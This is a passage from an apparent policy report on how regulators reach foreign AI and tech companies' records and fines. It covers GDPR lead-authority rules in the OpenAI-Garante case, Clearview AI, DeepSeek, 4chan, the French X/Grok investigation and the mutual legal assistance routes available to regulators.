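A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can pursue it. Appointing a representative doesn't change this, and in the European Data Protection Board's view, neither does having an office with no say over the data. The Board advised in February 2024 that a main establishment must decide how and why the company uses personal data, and have the power to carry out those decisions.

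### OpenAI and the Court of Rome

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, investigated the launch and fined the company €15 million. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine because OpenAI already had an establishment in Ireland by the time the Garante reached its decision.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
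| 20 March 2023 | A bug shows some users the titles of other people's conversations |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante temporarily bans ChatGPT from using Italians' data |
| 11 April 2023 | The Garante suspends the ban and orders changes |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens penalty proceedings |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's regulator formally recognizes the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment |
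| 2 November 2024 | The Garante imposes the fine |
| 21 March 2025 | The Rome court suspends the fine on condition that OpenAI provides a guarantee for the full amount |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annulls the decision |

The Garante had found that OpenAI failed to report the data breach, had not identified a legal basis for training on personal data, told users too little, and had no system for checking their ages. It also found that OpenAI had not run an information campaign the Garante ordered in April 2023. OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) deals only with the first, competence, so the judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

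The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an establishment in the middle of a case, so Judge Damiana Colla relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless an authority has already adopted a final decision. Ireland recognized the subsidiary almost nine months before the Garante decided, so the Garante should have sent the whole file to Dublin.

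The Garante had transferred only the breaches it considered continuing and kept those it considered complete before 15 February 2024. It argued that the rules in force when OpenAI committed a breach should determine who could punish it, and that the Board's opinion covered only continuing breaches.

The judge rejected both arguments. The opinion describes the problem as concerning "mainly" continuing breaches, and she took "mainly" to mean that the opinion covers other breaches too. She also held that a court must settle competence before it examines the merits. Under the Garante's approach, a court would first have to decide whether each breach was over, and several authorities could end up handling parts of the same case. She considered the rule about which law applies over time irrelevant because only the facts had changed. She found none of the exceptions applied, including those for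 local cases and urgent measures.

The judge relied on the Irish regulator's recognition of the subsidiary. The judgment does not examine whether staff in Dublin actually decided how ChatGPT used European data. Under the Board's 2024 advice, where people make those decisions would matter a great deal.

### Criticism and defence of the ruling

Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, published the main criticism, *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They argue that the judge took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. A lead authority's power comes from a company's establishment in the Union, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. Christakis and Monga fear that no authority can now punish what a company does before it sets up in the Union.

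The unreported data breach is their best example. OpenAI had 72 hours to notify the authorities, and that period ended before the Irish subsidiary existed, so Ireland's regulator probably could not have been the lead authority for that failure at the time.

They also apply the ruling to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no establishment in the Union. If DeepSeek obtained recognition for a subsidiary a month before one of these authorities imposed a fine, all of them would lose their cases.

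The defence of the annulment is that the case has only moved to another regulator. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) says the allegations remain intact and Ireland's regulator will presumably deal with them. The law firm stresses that the other authorities investigating ChatGPT had passed their files to Ireland. It thinks the date of a final decision is a clearer test of which regulator has jurisdiction than the nature of the breach.

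The defence has a good textual point. The Board's opinion provides that the new lead authority continues the proceedings, so if the opinion covers completed breaches, as the judge held, Ireland should be able to punish them. But the opinion does not bind courts, and an Irish judge could read it differently. The behaviour of the other authorities is weaker evidence, because they may have transferred only continuing matters. A footnote in a 2024 report by the Board's ChatGPT taskforce supports the Garante's distinction, calling for the transfer of cases about infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature" (quoted in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026).

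Only an Irish decision on the launch period or a ruling from the EU's top court would settle the matter. Christakis and Monga want an Italian court to refer the question to the EU court.

The Garante could appeal to Italy's highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation. In March 2026 it said it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the judge's reasons, which became public on 28 May. No report of an appeal has appeared since, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment. An unreported appeal could still be pending.

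### Did OpenAI choose Ireland to escape Italy?

The judge made no finding about OpenAI's motives and didn't need to. The dates are mixed evidence of motive. OpenAI set up the subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, so it wasn't reacting to the ban. It obtained recognition 20 days after the Garante opened penalty proceedings, which looks more suspicious. But in late December 2023, about four weeks before those proceedings began, OpenAI had told European users that the Irish company would take charge of their data on 15 February.

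By December, however, the Garante had been investigating for nine months, and authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany had also started inquiries. OpenAI had an obvious interest in dealing with one regulator, which the GDPR allows any company that sets up in the Union to do. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits pressure from regulators with helping to persuade AI companies to set up there. No internal document has emerged showing how much weight OpenAI gave to the Italian case.

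Even with such a document, the move would not clearly meet this report's definition of arbitrage, because there is no sign that it made OpenAI's records harder to get. The company had answered the Garante's requests for information in May and November 2023. The move changed which authority could use the answers.

The ruling could still tempt other companies. PPC Land describes a sequence in which a foreign developer launches without an office, puts up with early bans and information requests, and opens a subsidiary in a friendly member state before a final decision. ADVANT Nctm likewise advises companies to treat the choice of country as a "strategic lever" for managing risk. However, the subsidiary must be genuine, and a court elsewhere may disagree with the ruling, which came from a single first-instance judge in Rome. The plan also offers no protection from urgent measures. Within weeks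 of Italy's temporary ban, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check.

### What Ireland's regulator has done since

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had published no decision on ChatGPT's launch by June 2026, more than two years after it became OpenAI's lead authority. The only decision published by any other European authority was Italy's, which was annulled.

The Commission has been more active against companies it already supervised. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. The Commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

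The campaign group noyb calculates that the Commission has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has imposed, according to PPC Land. Noyb is one of the Commission's fiercest critics, and much of the money is uncollected because companies are challenging the largest fines in court. But a company choosing a regulator would care about the delay whatever its cause.

### Facebook's change of terms in 2018

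Facebook moved users in the opposite direction. Until 2018, all Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with Facebook Ireland. In April of that year, a month before the GDPR took effect, Reuters reported that Facebook would keep this arrangement only for Europeans. About 1.5 billion people in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, roughly 70% of its users, would have a contract with the American company instead.

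The GDPR covers what an establishment in the Union does with personal data, wherever the people concerned live. A Brazilian user whose data Facebook Ireland was responsible for could therefore have complained to the Irish regulator, which would soon have been able to impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. After the change, that user had to rely on American or Brazilian law.

Facebook said it applied the same privacy protections everywhere and made the change because EU law requires particular wording in privacy notices. That requirement could explain the separate notices, but it is a weaker explanation for changing the company responsible for the data, since Facebook Ireland could have issued both versions. The timing also suggests that exposure to the new fines played a part, although no court has examined the question.

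The effect on a regulator goes beyond fines. Facebook only had to rewrite a contract for Ireland to lose most of its basis for demanding records about 1.5 billion people. Neither company had to move a server when OpenAI used a subsidiary to come under a particular regulator and Facebook used one to leave that regulator's jurisdiction.

### A fine that Ireland could not take over

Choosing Ireland works only under laws that have a one-stop shop. On 14 November 2026 the Garante fined Meta's Irish company €805 million over a Facebook feature that suggests photos from a user's phone for posting. It found that the Android app had access to Italian users' photos without their specific consent. According to the release reprinted in imgpress' *Facebook* (2026), the Garante acted under Italy's version of the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law that protects the information on people's devices. Meta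 objected that the Irish regulator had jurisdiction, but the Garante replied that the ePrivacy rules contain no one-stop shop.

The case also shows that a regulator can establish some breaches without the company's records. *Italy's Garante fines Meta €805m over Facebook access to Android photos* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Garante did its own technical analysis of the app and cited Meta's limited cooperation as a reason for a higher fine. The Garante could show that the permission let the app read a user's entire photo archive, but it could not verify which photos Facebook used. The fine did not depend on that, because gaining access without consent was already a breach. A claim that Meta had used the photos to train AI, which Meta denies, would be much harder to prove from outside the company, and the Garante did not examine it.

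B's regulator is in a similar position. The AI Act has no general one-stop shop for hiring systems, so the developer couldn't escape an authority in B by opening an office in another member state. It might, however, be able to shift a GDPR complaint about the same CVs that way.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected tens of billions of photos from the internet and sells police forces a tool that identifies people from their faces. It has no establishment in the European Union, so each European authority could act alone, and several did. Authorities in Canada and Australia had already ruled against it.

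| Country | Decision | Fine | Payment reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (British Columbia, Alberta, Quebec) | Orders in 2021 to stop collecting and delete residents' images | None | Not applicable |
| Australia | Order in 2021 to stop collecting and delete images | None | Not applicable |
| Italy | Fine and deletion order, 2022 | €20 million | None |
| United Kingdom | Fine and deletion order, 2022 | £7.5 million | None, still in litigation |
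| Greece | Fine and deletion order, 2022 | €20 million | None |
| France | Fine and deletion order, 2022, and a penalty for ignoring the order, 2023 | €20 million plus €5.2 million | None |
| Austria | Deletion order, 2023 | None | Not applicable |
| Netherlands | Fine and order to stop, 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for non-compliance | None |

The fines from the four EU countries add up to about €96 million, not counting any further Dutch penalty. The Garante collected just over €37 million from all companies in 2025, according to its *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). Collecting Clearview's Italian fine would have raised that total by more than half.

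Clearview says the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU, and it has called the Dutch decision unenforceable. Even if it is wrong about the GDPR, it may be right about enforcement, because American courts generally don't collect penalties for foreign governments and Clearview has nothing in Europe for an authority to seize. The French authority set a penalty of €100,000 a day to force Clearview to comply, but the company sent no proof that it had.

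The authorities ruled against Clearview without needing its internal records. Some Europeans had asked the company what it held on them and received their own photos. But the authorities would need access to Clearview's database to check whether it had deleted anything, and no European authority has obtained that access.

The courts have increasingly sided with the regulators. In 2023 a UK tribunal overturned the fine because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work it considered outside the scope of the law. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that Clearview's activities related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, and that having foreign governments as customers didn't exempt a private company from the law. It returned the case to the lower tribunal, which still has to rule on Clearview's other objections to the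 fine.

British Columbia's Supreme Court upheld the provincial privacy commissioner's order against Clearview in December 2024, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the company's appeal in 2026. Clearview had left the Canadian market in 2020 and argued that the province had no jurisdiction over it. It also said it couldn't tell which photos showed people from British Columbia. The commissioner had answered that Clearview was already filtering out photos linked to Illinois because of a lawsuit there.

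Plaintiffs suing under Illinois's biometric privacy law had leverage that foreign authorities lacked, and they got more from Clearview than all those authorities together. Clearview settled a group of their lawsuits by giving the people affected a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million when a federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025. They had to accept shares because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment.

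European campaigners and officials have since turned their attention to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold directors personally liable, and noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025. Managers who want to travel to Europe might take the threat of personal liability or prosecution more seriously than the company has taken its fines.

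Clearview is an American company that stayed in the United States and didn't need to move anything to get this result, so it is not an example of jurisdictional arbitrage as defined here.

### DeepSeek in Europe

DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in Italy in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, where they stored it, and whether they used it for training. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

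The Garante called the answer completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and it opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could keep using it for at least a while.

The reply was legally weak, since the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the Union. But the Garante never got a proper answer to its questions. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it kept users' data on servers in China. The Chinese blocking rules described earlier would require the company to get official approval before handing any records to a foreign authority.

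DeepSeek has cooperated with at least one Italian regulator. The competition authority had opened a separate case over the company's failure to warn users clearly that its answers might be false, and closed it around the start of 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings in Italian. The company may have found this easier because displaying a warning doesn't require it to disclose anything about its data.

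German authorities tried to act through the app stores. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Both companies have European establishments and can be fined.

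The report obliged them to review the app promptly and decide what to do, but not to remove it, and neither company is known to have removed it in response. Removal would have made DeepSeek harder for new users to get, but it would not have brought Kamp any closer to the data in China. Her method also does little about a model whose weights anyone can download, as DeepSeek's can be. Other companies can run it on their own servers, where their logs may be easier for a European authority to reach.

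Smaller companies abroad have responded in different ways. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000. According to Radiocor's *AI*, one of the violations was its delay in appointing an EU representative, whom regulators can contact, so the company did eventually appoint one. In 2025 the Garante restricted Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images of real people and whose operator is registered in the British Virgin Islands.

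### 4chan and Ofcom

4chan refuses more openly than any of these developers. In April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's assessment of the risk that users would encounter illegal content, and later asked for its worldwide revenue, which Ofcom needs to calculate the maximum fine. 4chan supplied neither. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, plus £100 for each further day of refusal, up to 60 days. The site's lawyers said it would not pay, and 4chan sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington.

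Ofcom's later fine of £520,000 was mostly for 4chan's lack of age checks, which anyone can confirm by visiting the site. As with Clearview, the regulator could prove what was publicly visible but couldn't obtain information the company kept private.

### Jurisdiction, records and money

A regulator may have jurisdiction over a case without being able to get the company's records or collect a fine. Regulators acting against Clearview have won most of their arguments about jurisdiction but received nothing from the company. In OpenAI's case, the Garante had the company's answers and a guarantee for the full €15 million fine, but lost because it lacked jurisdiction.

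The companies responded differently mainly because of what each had to lose. OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian users, so it answered questions, changed its product and provided the guarantee. Clearview had already given up on Europe as a market, and 4chan has no British office or staff.

The developer in the test case is closer to OpenAI, even if it has no office in B, because employers there pay for its product. Suppose they pay €2 million a year and B's regulator fines the developer €15 million. If B's law lets the regulator collect what the employers owe, a full year's fees would cover 13% of the fine. The developer would probably leave before then, and the employers would have to find another way to screen applicants. The threat of losing €2 million a year might persuade the developer to hand over its logs. But if it expected the test report with the 0.6 ratio to cost it more than that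 in other countries, it could leave B and keep the report in C.

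## Mutual legal assistance and its alternatives

B's regulator could also ask C's government to collect the files. For a criminal case, the usual procedure is mutual legal assistance (MLA), in which one state gathers evidence on its own territory for another, normally because a treaty requires it to. This avoids the problem of enforcement jurisdiction, since C's own police and courts obtain the files.

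### From a prosecutor to a foreign court and back

France and the United States signed a fairly typical modern treaty in 1998. The State Department's commentary, printed in the US Senate's *Treaty with France on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2000), explains it article by article. A French request to the United States goes through these steps:

1. A French prosecutor or investigating judge writes the request, which must contain the details the treaty lists and can propose a time limit.
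2. The French Ministry of Justice sends it to the US Justice Department. These are the two countries' central authorities, the offices that exchange requests. In an emergency the French can send an advance copy by any means, including Interpol.
3. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs check the request against the treaty and American law.
4. An American prosecutor asks a federal court for a subpoena or search warrant. The French request must contain enough information to justify a search under American law.
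5. American officials collect the evidence, attach certificates that make business records admissible in France, and return everything through the same two offices.

The Justice Department has to answer questions about progress, but the treaty does not set a date by which it must deliver the evidence.

### Refusal and dual criminality

The United States may refuse a French request if the offence is political, or if helping would harm its "sovereignty, security, public order, or other essential interests". Before refusing, it must discuss with France whether it could help on certain conditions, and if it still refuses, it must give a reason. The Council of Europe's *Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (1959), the main European treaty, allows refusal on similar grounds and also for tax offences. The state that receives the request decides what its essential interests are, and they can cover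 a great deal.

Many states also require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, particularly before they will carry out a search. The French-American treaty does not list a lack of dual criminality among its grounds for refusal, but the requirement could matter a lot in AI cases. In France, an employer who deliberately rejects a candidate because of her sex commits a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. American federal law treats the same act as a civil wrong. A country that had laws like the American ones and required dual criminality could therefore refuse a request about the hiring model.

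### Delay

In December 2013, President Obama's surveillance review panel estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a foreign request. A year later, a Council of Europe committee found that six to 24 months was normal. The European Commission still cited ten months when it argued for the faster EU procedure that legislators adopted in 2023. Newer official averages are hard to find, so it is hard to tell whether the process has improved. The US Department of Justice's *Audit of the Criminal Division’s Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) records that the Office of International Affairs decided in 2013 that it needed to reform its handling of requests to address "a critical vulnerability to national security". Ministries can move faster when they want to, as France offered to do for Canada in OVHcloud's case.

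Some of the evidence in the test case would be lost during a ten-month wait. Suppose B's prosecutor sends a request on 1 January and C's court order reaches the developer on 1 November. If the developer keeps logs for six months, it will by then have lawfully deleted every log from before May, including those showing how it scored the applicants who complained.

The 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has about 80 parties, offers a partial remedy. While preparing a full request, one party can ask another to have stored computer data preserved for at least 60 days, and each party must have a contact point available 24 hours a day. Any stored data qualifies, so B could have the test reports preserved along with the logs.

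### Why most AI regulators can't use the treaties

Even a fast treaty procedure would do little for most AI regulators, because they are administrative bodies and the treaties mainly serve criminal cases. The French-American treaty covers "criminal investigations or proceedings". In the United States, agencies that investigate crimes and refer them to prosecutors may also make requests, but in France only judicial authorities, including prosecutors, may do so. France's data protection authority therefore could not use this treaty to check a developer's compliance with the AI Act.

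A regulator can pass its file to a prosecutor if the conduct might be a crime. But criminal law often requires proof of intent, so the prosecutor would have to show that somebody meant to discriminate, while the regulator may need only the 30% and 18% pass rates to show that the model puts women at a disadvantage. The best evidence of intent is probably in the decision records, which are in C.

The country that supplies the evidence may also attach conditions. Under the French-American treaty, it can forbid use of the evidence in any other proceeding without its consent. B's prosecutor could therefore receive the logs but be unable to share them with the regulator who needed them, at least until they became public at trial.

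Section 1782 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code offers a way around both problems if the developer or its records are in the United States. It lets a federal court order a person in its district to provide evidence for a proceeding before a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004) the Supreme Court held that the European Commission counted as a tribunal when it decided competition cases, and that AMD, which had complained to the Commission about Intel, could apply for evidence itself. On that reasoning, B's regulator might count as a tribunal if it decides cases, and the rejected applicants might be able to request evidence themselves. But the judge has discretion to refuse, and AMD's own application failed after the Supreme Court's ruling.

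### The French investigation of X and Grok

The most prominent recent test of mutual legal assistance in an AI case involves Elon Musk's social network X and Grok, the chatbot his company xAI built into it.

The case began as a dispute about X's recommendation algorithm. On 12 January 2025, a member of the French parliament and a senior official at a public institution separately reported suspicions that the algorithm had been used for foreign interference, according to the Paris prosecutor's office (2025). That July, prosecutors asked X for access to the algorithm and for real-time data on all users' posts. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that X refused and called the investigation politically motivated.

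In November 2025 the prosecutors also began examining French-language posts generated by Grok containing the claim that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Around the new year Grok produced many sexualized images of real women and of children at users' request, which gave the prosecutors more to investigate.

On 3 February 2026 French gendarmes searched X's Paris offices with Europol present. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and called X employees as witnesses for the same week. It said the executives could explain their position and any steps they planned to take to comply. In March the prosecutors also sent information to the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because they suspected that somebody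 had deliberately stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing (Petrequin, 2026).

Shortly before the interviews, the Justice Department refused to help. Its Office of International Affairs sent France's justice ministry a two-page letter, which the Wall Street Journal obtained. The letter turned down several requests, including one for help in compelling Musk and other X executives to give interviews, according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026). It gave two main reasons:

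- The requests were "an effort to entangle the United States in a politically charged criminal proceeding", one that aimed to regulate a social media company's business through prosecution.
- The investigation sought to use French criminal law to regulate a public forum in a way that conflicted with the First Amendment.

This reasoning fits the treaty's exception for essential interests better than its exception for political offences, since possessing images of child abuse is not a political crime by any ordinary definition. It is also easier to apply to some parts of the case than others, because the First Amendment would protect a great deal of Holocaust denial but not images of child abuse. The treaty calls for a discussion of partial or conditional help before any refusal, and it would have been natural to separate the two kinds of material here. Whether the governments had that discussion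 is not public.

The prosecutors said they had no knowledge of the letter and stressed their independence (Sultan and Hummel, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*). They may well have been unaware of it, because replies go to the ministry.

Neither Musk nor Yaccarino appeared on 20 April. Prosecutors said this was no obstacle to continuing (AFP, *Musk snubs Paris prosecutors’ summons over X, Grok*, 2026), and on 6 May they opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed nine groups of suspected offences, including complicity in possessing child abuse images, sexual deepfakes, unlawful collection of personal data, and denial of crimes against humanity using Grok. It asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp and two xAI companies under formal investigation, the French procedure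 for naming a suspect against whom there is serious evidence, well before any conviction. If the suspects didn't respond to a summons, the judges could issue a warrant, which would also place them under formal investigation.

The judges do not appear to have placed Musk under formal investigation by late August. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) describes a book in which the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was still calling for it.

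On 24 September the US Department of Justice announced in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) that it had applied to support X and Musk in a separate case before the EU's General Court. X and Musk want the court to annul a European Commission decision of December 2025 that fined X €120 million for breaches such as denying researchers access to data.

### What the refusal stopped

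Because of the refusal, American officials will not question Musk or X's American staff on France's behalf. An xAI official thanked the Justice Department for this. The refusal also makes it much harder for the French to get the records they requested from X in July 2025, unless X kept copies in Paris or an American judge agreed to help under section 1782. A judge who knew of the Justice Department's objections might be reluctant to do so.

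It did not stop France from acting at home. The search had already taken place, and the judges could take over the case without American permission. The prosecutors also have a good deal of public evidence, since Grok posted many of its images and its claims about Auschwitz on X. But they lack evidence of why Grok did this and what X's managers knew.

The suspects also face some personal risk. If the judges issue an arrest warrant, Musk could be arrested on arriving in France, and probably elsewhere in the EU. The same unit had arrested Telegram's founder at an airport, but Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, thinks this was never likely to happen to Musk because he is American and has Washington's support. Uren still writes that a lawyer would not recommend a trip to Paris, and notes that the EU can still fine X or suspend it under the Digital Services Act.

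X is an American company that kept its evidence in the United States, and the US government declined to help France. No one has shown that X moved its records to escape French enforcement. An AI developer could get the same protection without jurisdictional arbitrage if its home government disliked the regulator's law.

### Faster routes for criminal evidence

Governments have designed several ways to shorten the procedure, mostly by letting investigators send orders straight to a company abroad.

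Under the American CLOUD Act, the United States can sign agreements that let each country's investigators order data directly from the other's providers. These agreements remove American legal barriers to disclosure, so an American provider can answer a foreign order without waiting for an American court. Whether the order is binding depends on the law of the country that issued it. The British agreement covers crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and British authorities can't use it to target Americans or people in the United States. By October 2024, British authorities had made 20,142 requests, almost all for live interception, while American authorities had made 63.

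The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. A judge in one member state can order a service provider's office or legal representative in another to produce data, regardless of where the data are. A prosecutor can issue the order for basic subscriber data. Providers must normally answer within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, and face fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover if they don't. If a foreign law forbids disclosure, the provider can object, and a court in the issuing state decides.

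The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2022, would let investigators request subscriber details directly from a provider in another country. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is broader because it lets states request electronic evidence of serious crimes. It is also slower, because those requests go through governments, much as they do under existing treaties.

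| Route | Who may use it | What data | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act agreements | Criminal investigators in the partner countries | Users' content and records, and live interception | Set in each order | In force with the UK since October 2022 and Australia since January 2024 |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Judges, and prosecutors for subscriber data, in every member state except Denmark | Users' content, traffic and subscriber data | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Applies since 18 August 2026 |
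| Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Criminal investigators in states that have ratified | Subscriber data directly, traffic data through the other government | 30 days for direct requests | Needs five ratifications, and had two (Serbia and Japan) by mid-2025 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Criminal authorities in states that have ratified | Electronic evidence of crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years | None fixed | Needs 40 ratifications, opened for signature in October 2025 |

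The e-Evidence Regulation could already help in the X case. X has a European company, so a French judge could order it to hand over data on the accounts that requested or posted the images without asking the US government. For private messages, X would probably object that American law forbids it to give their contents to a foreign government. The order could not cover Grok's weights or X's internal emails, because the regulation concerns data that providers hold about their users.

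The CLOUD Act agreements and the Second Protocol both work better when the company is a third party than when it is the suspect and the evidence is its own test reports. The UN convention could cover such reports, since it includes any electronic evidence of a serious crime. But the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, which excludes hiring discrimination in France, where the maximum is three.

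### Agreements between regulators

Securities regulators faced a similar problem before AI regulators did, since a trader can manipulate a share price in one country through a bank account in another. In 2002 their international association, IOSCO, adopted a multilateral memorandum that about 130 authorities have since joined. It lets an authority ask its counterpart abroad directly, without going through a prosecutor or ministry, for bank records, brokerage records, the names of an account's real owners, or a person's statement.

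IOSCO's information-sharing agreement has two features that would be useful for AI. An authority can join only after IOSCO has checked that its domestic law lets it collect and share the information the agreement covers. And a member can't refuse a request on the ground that the conduct is legal in its own country. A stronger version from 2016 adds auditors' working papers, compelled testimony, and telephone and internet records. Members made a few hundred requests a year in the mid-2000s and more than 3,000 a year a decade later.

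The memorandum is not legally binding, and a member can refuse a request in the public or national interest. China's securities regulator joined in 2007, but American authorities still spent years trying to get Chinese audit firms' papers. Such an agreement mostly helps regulators whose governments are willing to cooperate but lack a procedure.

AI authorities have no comparable arrangement. Government AI safety institutes formed an international network in 2024, but its members share testing methods, and most have no power to compel a developer. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI requires its parties to exchange information but gives them no procedure for obtaining a company's records. Within the EU, the national authorities that enforce the AI Act must help one another, but this duty does not extend to C, which is not a member state.

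Some older arrangements could fill part of the gap. Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, the Federal Trade Commission can use its investigative powers to help a foreign agency that is pursuing deceptive practices or similar conduct. If the developer had advertised its hiring model as free of bias, B's consumer authority might use this route to get test results held in the United States. Privacy regulators also cooperate. The British and Australian authorities investigated Clearview together, though neither could compel access to its American offices.

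### The test case with a cooperative country C

Suppose that C has an assistance treaty with B, belongs to the Budapest Convention, and treats deliberate hiring discrimination as a crime.

B's regulator refers the case to a prosecutor, who gets the files in C preserved within days. The prosecutor then sends a full request for the logs on the 2,000 applicants, the pre-launch report containing the 0.6 ratio, and the version of the weights that scored them. The request should also ask C to let the regulator use the evidence, because C might otherwise limit its use to the criminal case. If the older averages still hold, the files arrive about ten months later.

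The files may arrive encrypted. If the developer keeps the keys in jurisdiction A, the prosecutor would also need to send a request there, and should probably send both requests at the start.

If no crime is suspected, B's regulator can only ask its counterpart in C for voluntary help. That counterpart may have no power over a developer that sells nothing in C, and C's law may not let it collect evidence for a foreign regulator. An agreement on the IOSCO model would solve both problems.

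### The test case with a hostile country C

An uncooperative C is the more realistic case, because a developer that chose C to hinder B is unlikely to have chosen a cooperative country. C can refuse the request by citing its essential interests, or leave it unanswered for two years. It may also warn the developer. The French-American treaty requires each side only to use its best efforts to keep a request confidential, and a hostile government may make little effort to do so.

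B can instead send its request to A, where the developer is registered and its engineers and managers work. If A's courts apply the control test, as American courts do with subpoenas, they can order the developer to bring its own files back from C. The employees who remember the report are also in A, and perhaps so are their copies of it. Moving the files to C therefore does little to obstruct a request to A, unless A is also unwilling to help or its courts defer to C's blocking law.

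France had no such alternative with X, because the government that refused was X's own. A hostile A would be much worse for B than a hostile C.

A refusal from C can still help B compel the developer to produce the files itself. Courts that weigh comity consider whether the evidence is available another way, and companies like OVHcloud argue that investigators should have used the treaty. The developer can no longer make that argument once B has tried the treaty and has C's refusal in writing.

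## Compelled access and penalties for refusal

Once C has refused in writing, B's regulator has to make the developer bring the files to B. An order to produce records, or to let officials examine a system, has little force without a penalty for ignoring it. B can penalize only what it can reach, which might be the company, its managers, its money or other firms it depends on. Even if the developer keeps all of these outside B, B still controls access to its market.

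### Fines on a company within reach

An American judge can hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order to produce records and fine it for every day it refuses. The fine stops when the company hands over the records, so the total depends on how long it holds out. The European Commission has a similar power in competition cases. In 2004 it ordered Microsoft to give rivals complete technical specifications for its server software. Microsoft's documents fell short, and in 2006 the Commission fined it €1.5 million a day for 187 days, or €280.5 million. Microsoft could not leave Europe without losing a large part of its sales, so it stayed and kept rewriting the documents.

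Daily fines worked less well on Marc Rich's Swiss company. During the case, the company sold its American subsidiary to some of its executives, and the courts treated the sale as a way to avoid paying. The company eventually paid about $21 million, less than half of the $48 million in tax that prosecutors accused Rich of evading. In August 1983 the Swiss authorities seized the papers prosecutors still wanted, so the company could no longer send them. Rich stayed in Switzerland, and President Clinton pardoned him in 2001.

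The EU AI Act relies on larger, one-off fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do this if the provider intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access for an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

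Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" only in a sentence about setting the amount, and the power itself covers only fines. A provider determined to refuse a request may therefore face only one fine, though refusing a second request would presumably be a second breach. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Under the Commission's implementing rules, the five-year limit on imposing a fine restarts with each new request, up to a total of ten years, so a provider can't avoid a fine just by stalling for five years.

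A US Senate bill introduced on 24 September would subject AI companies to civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

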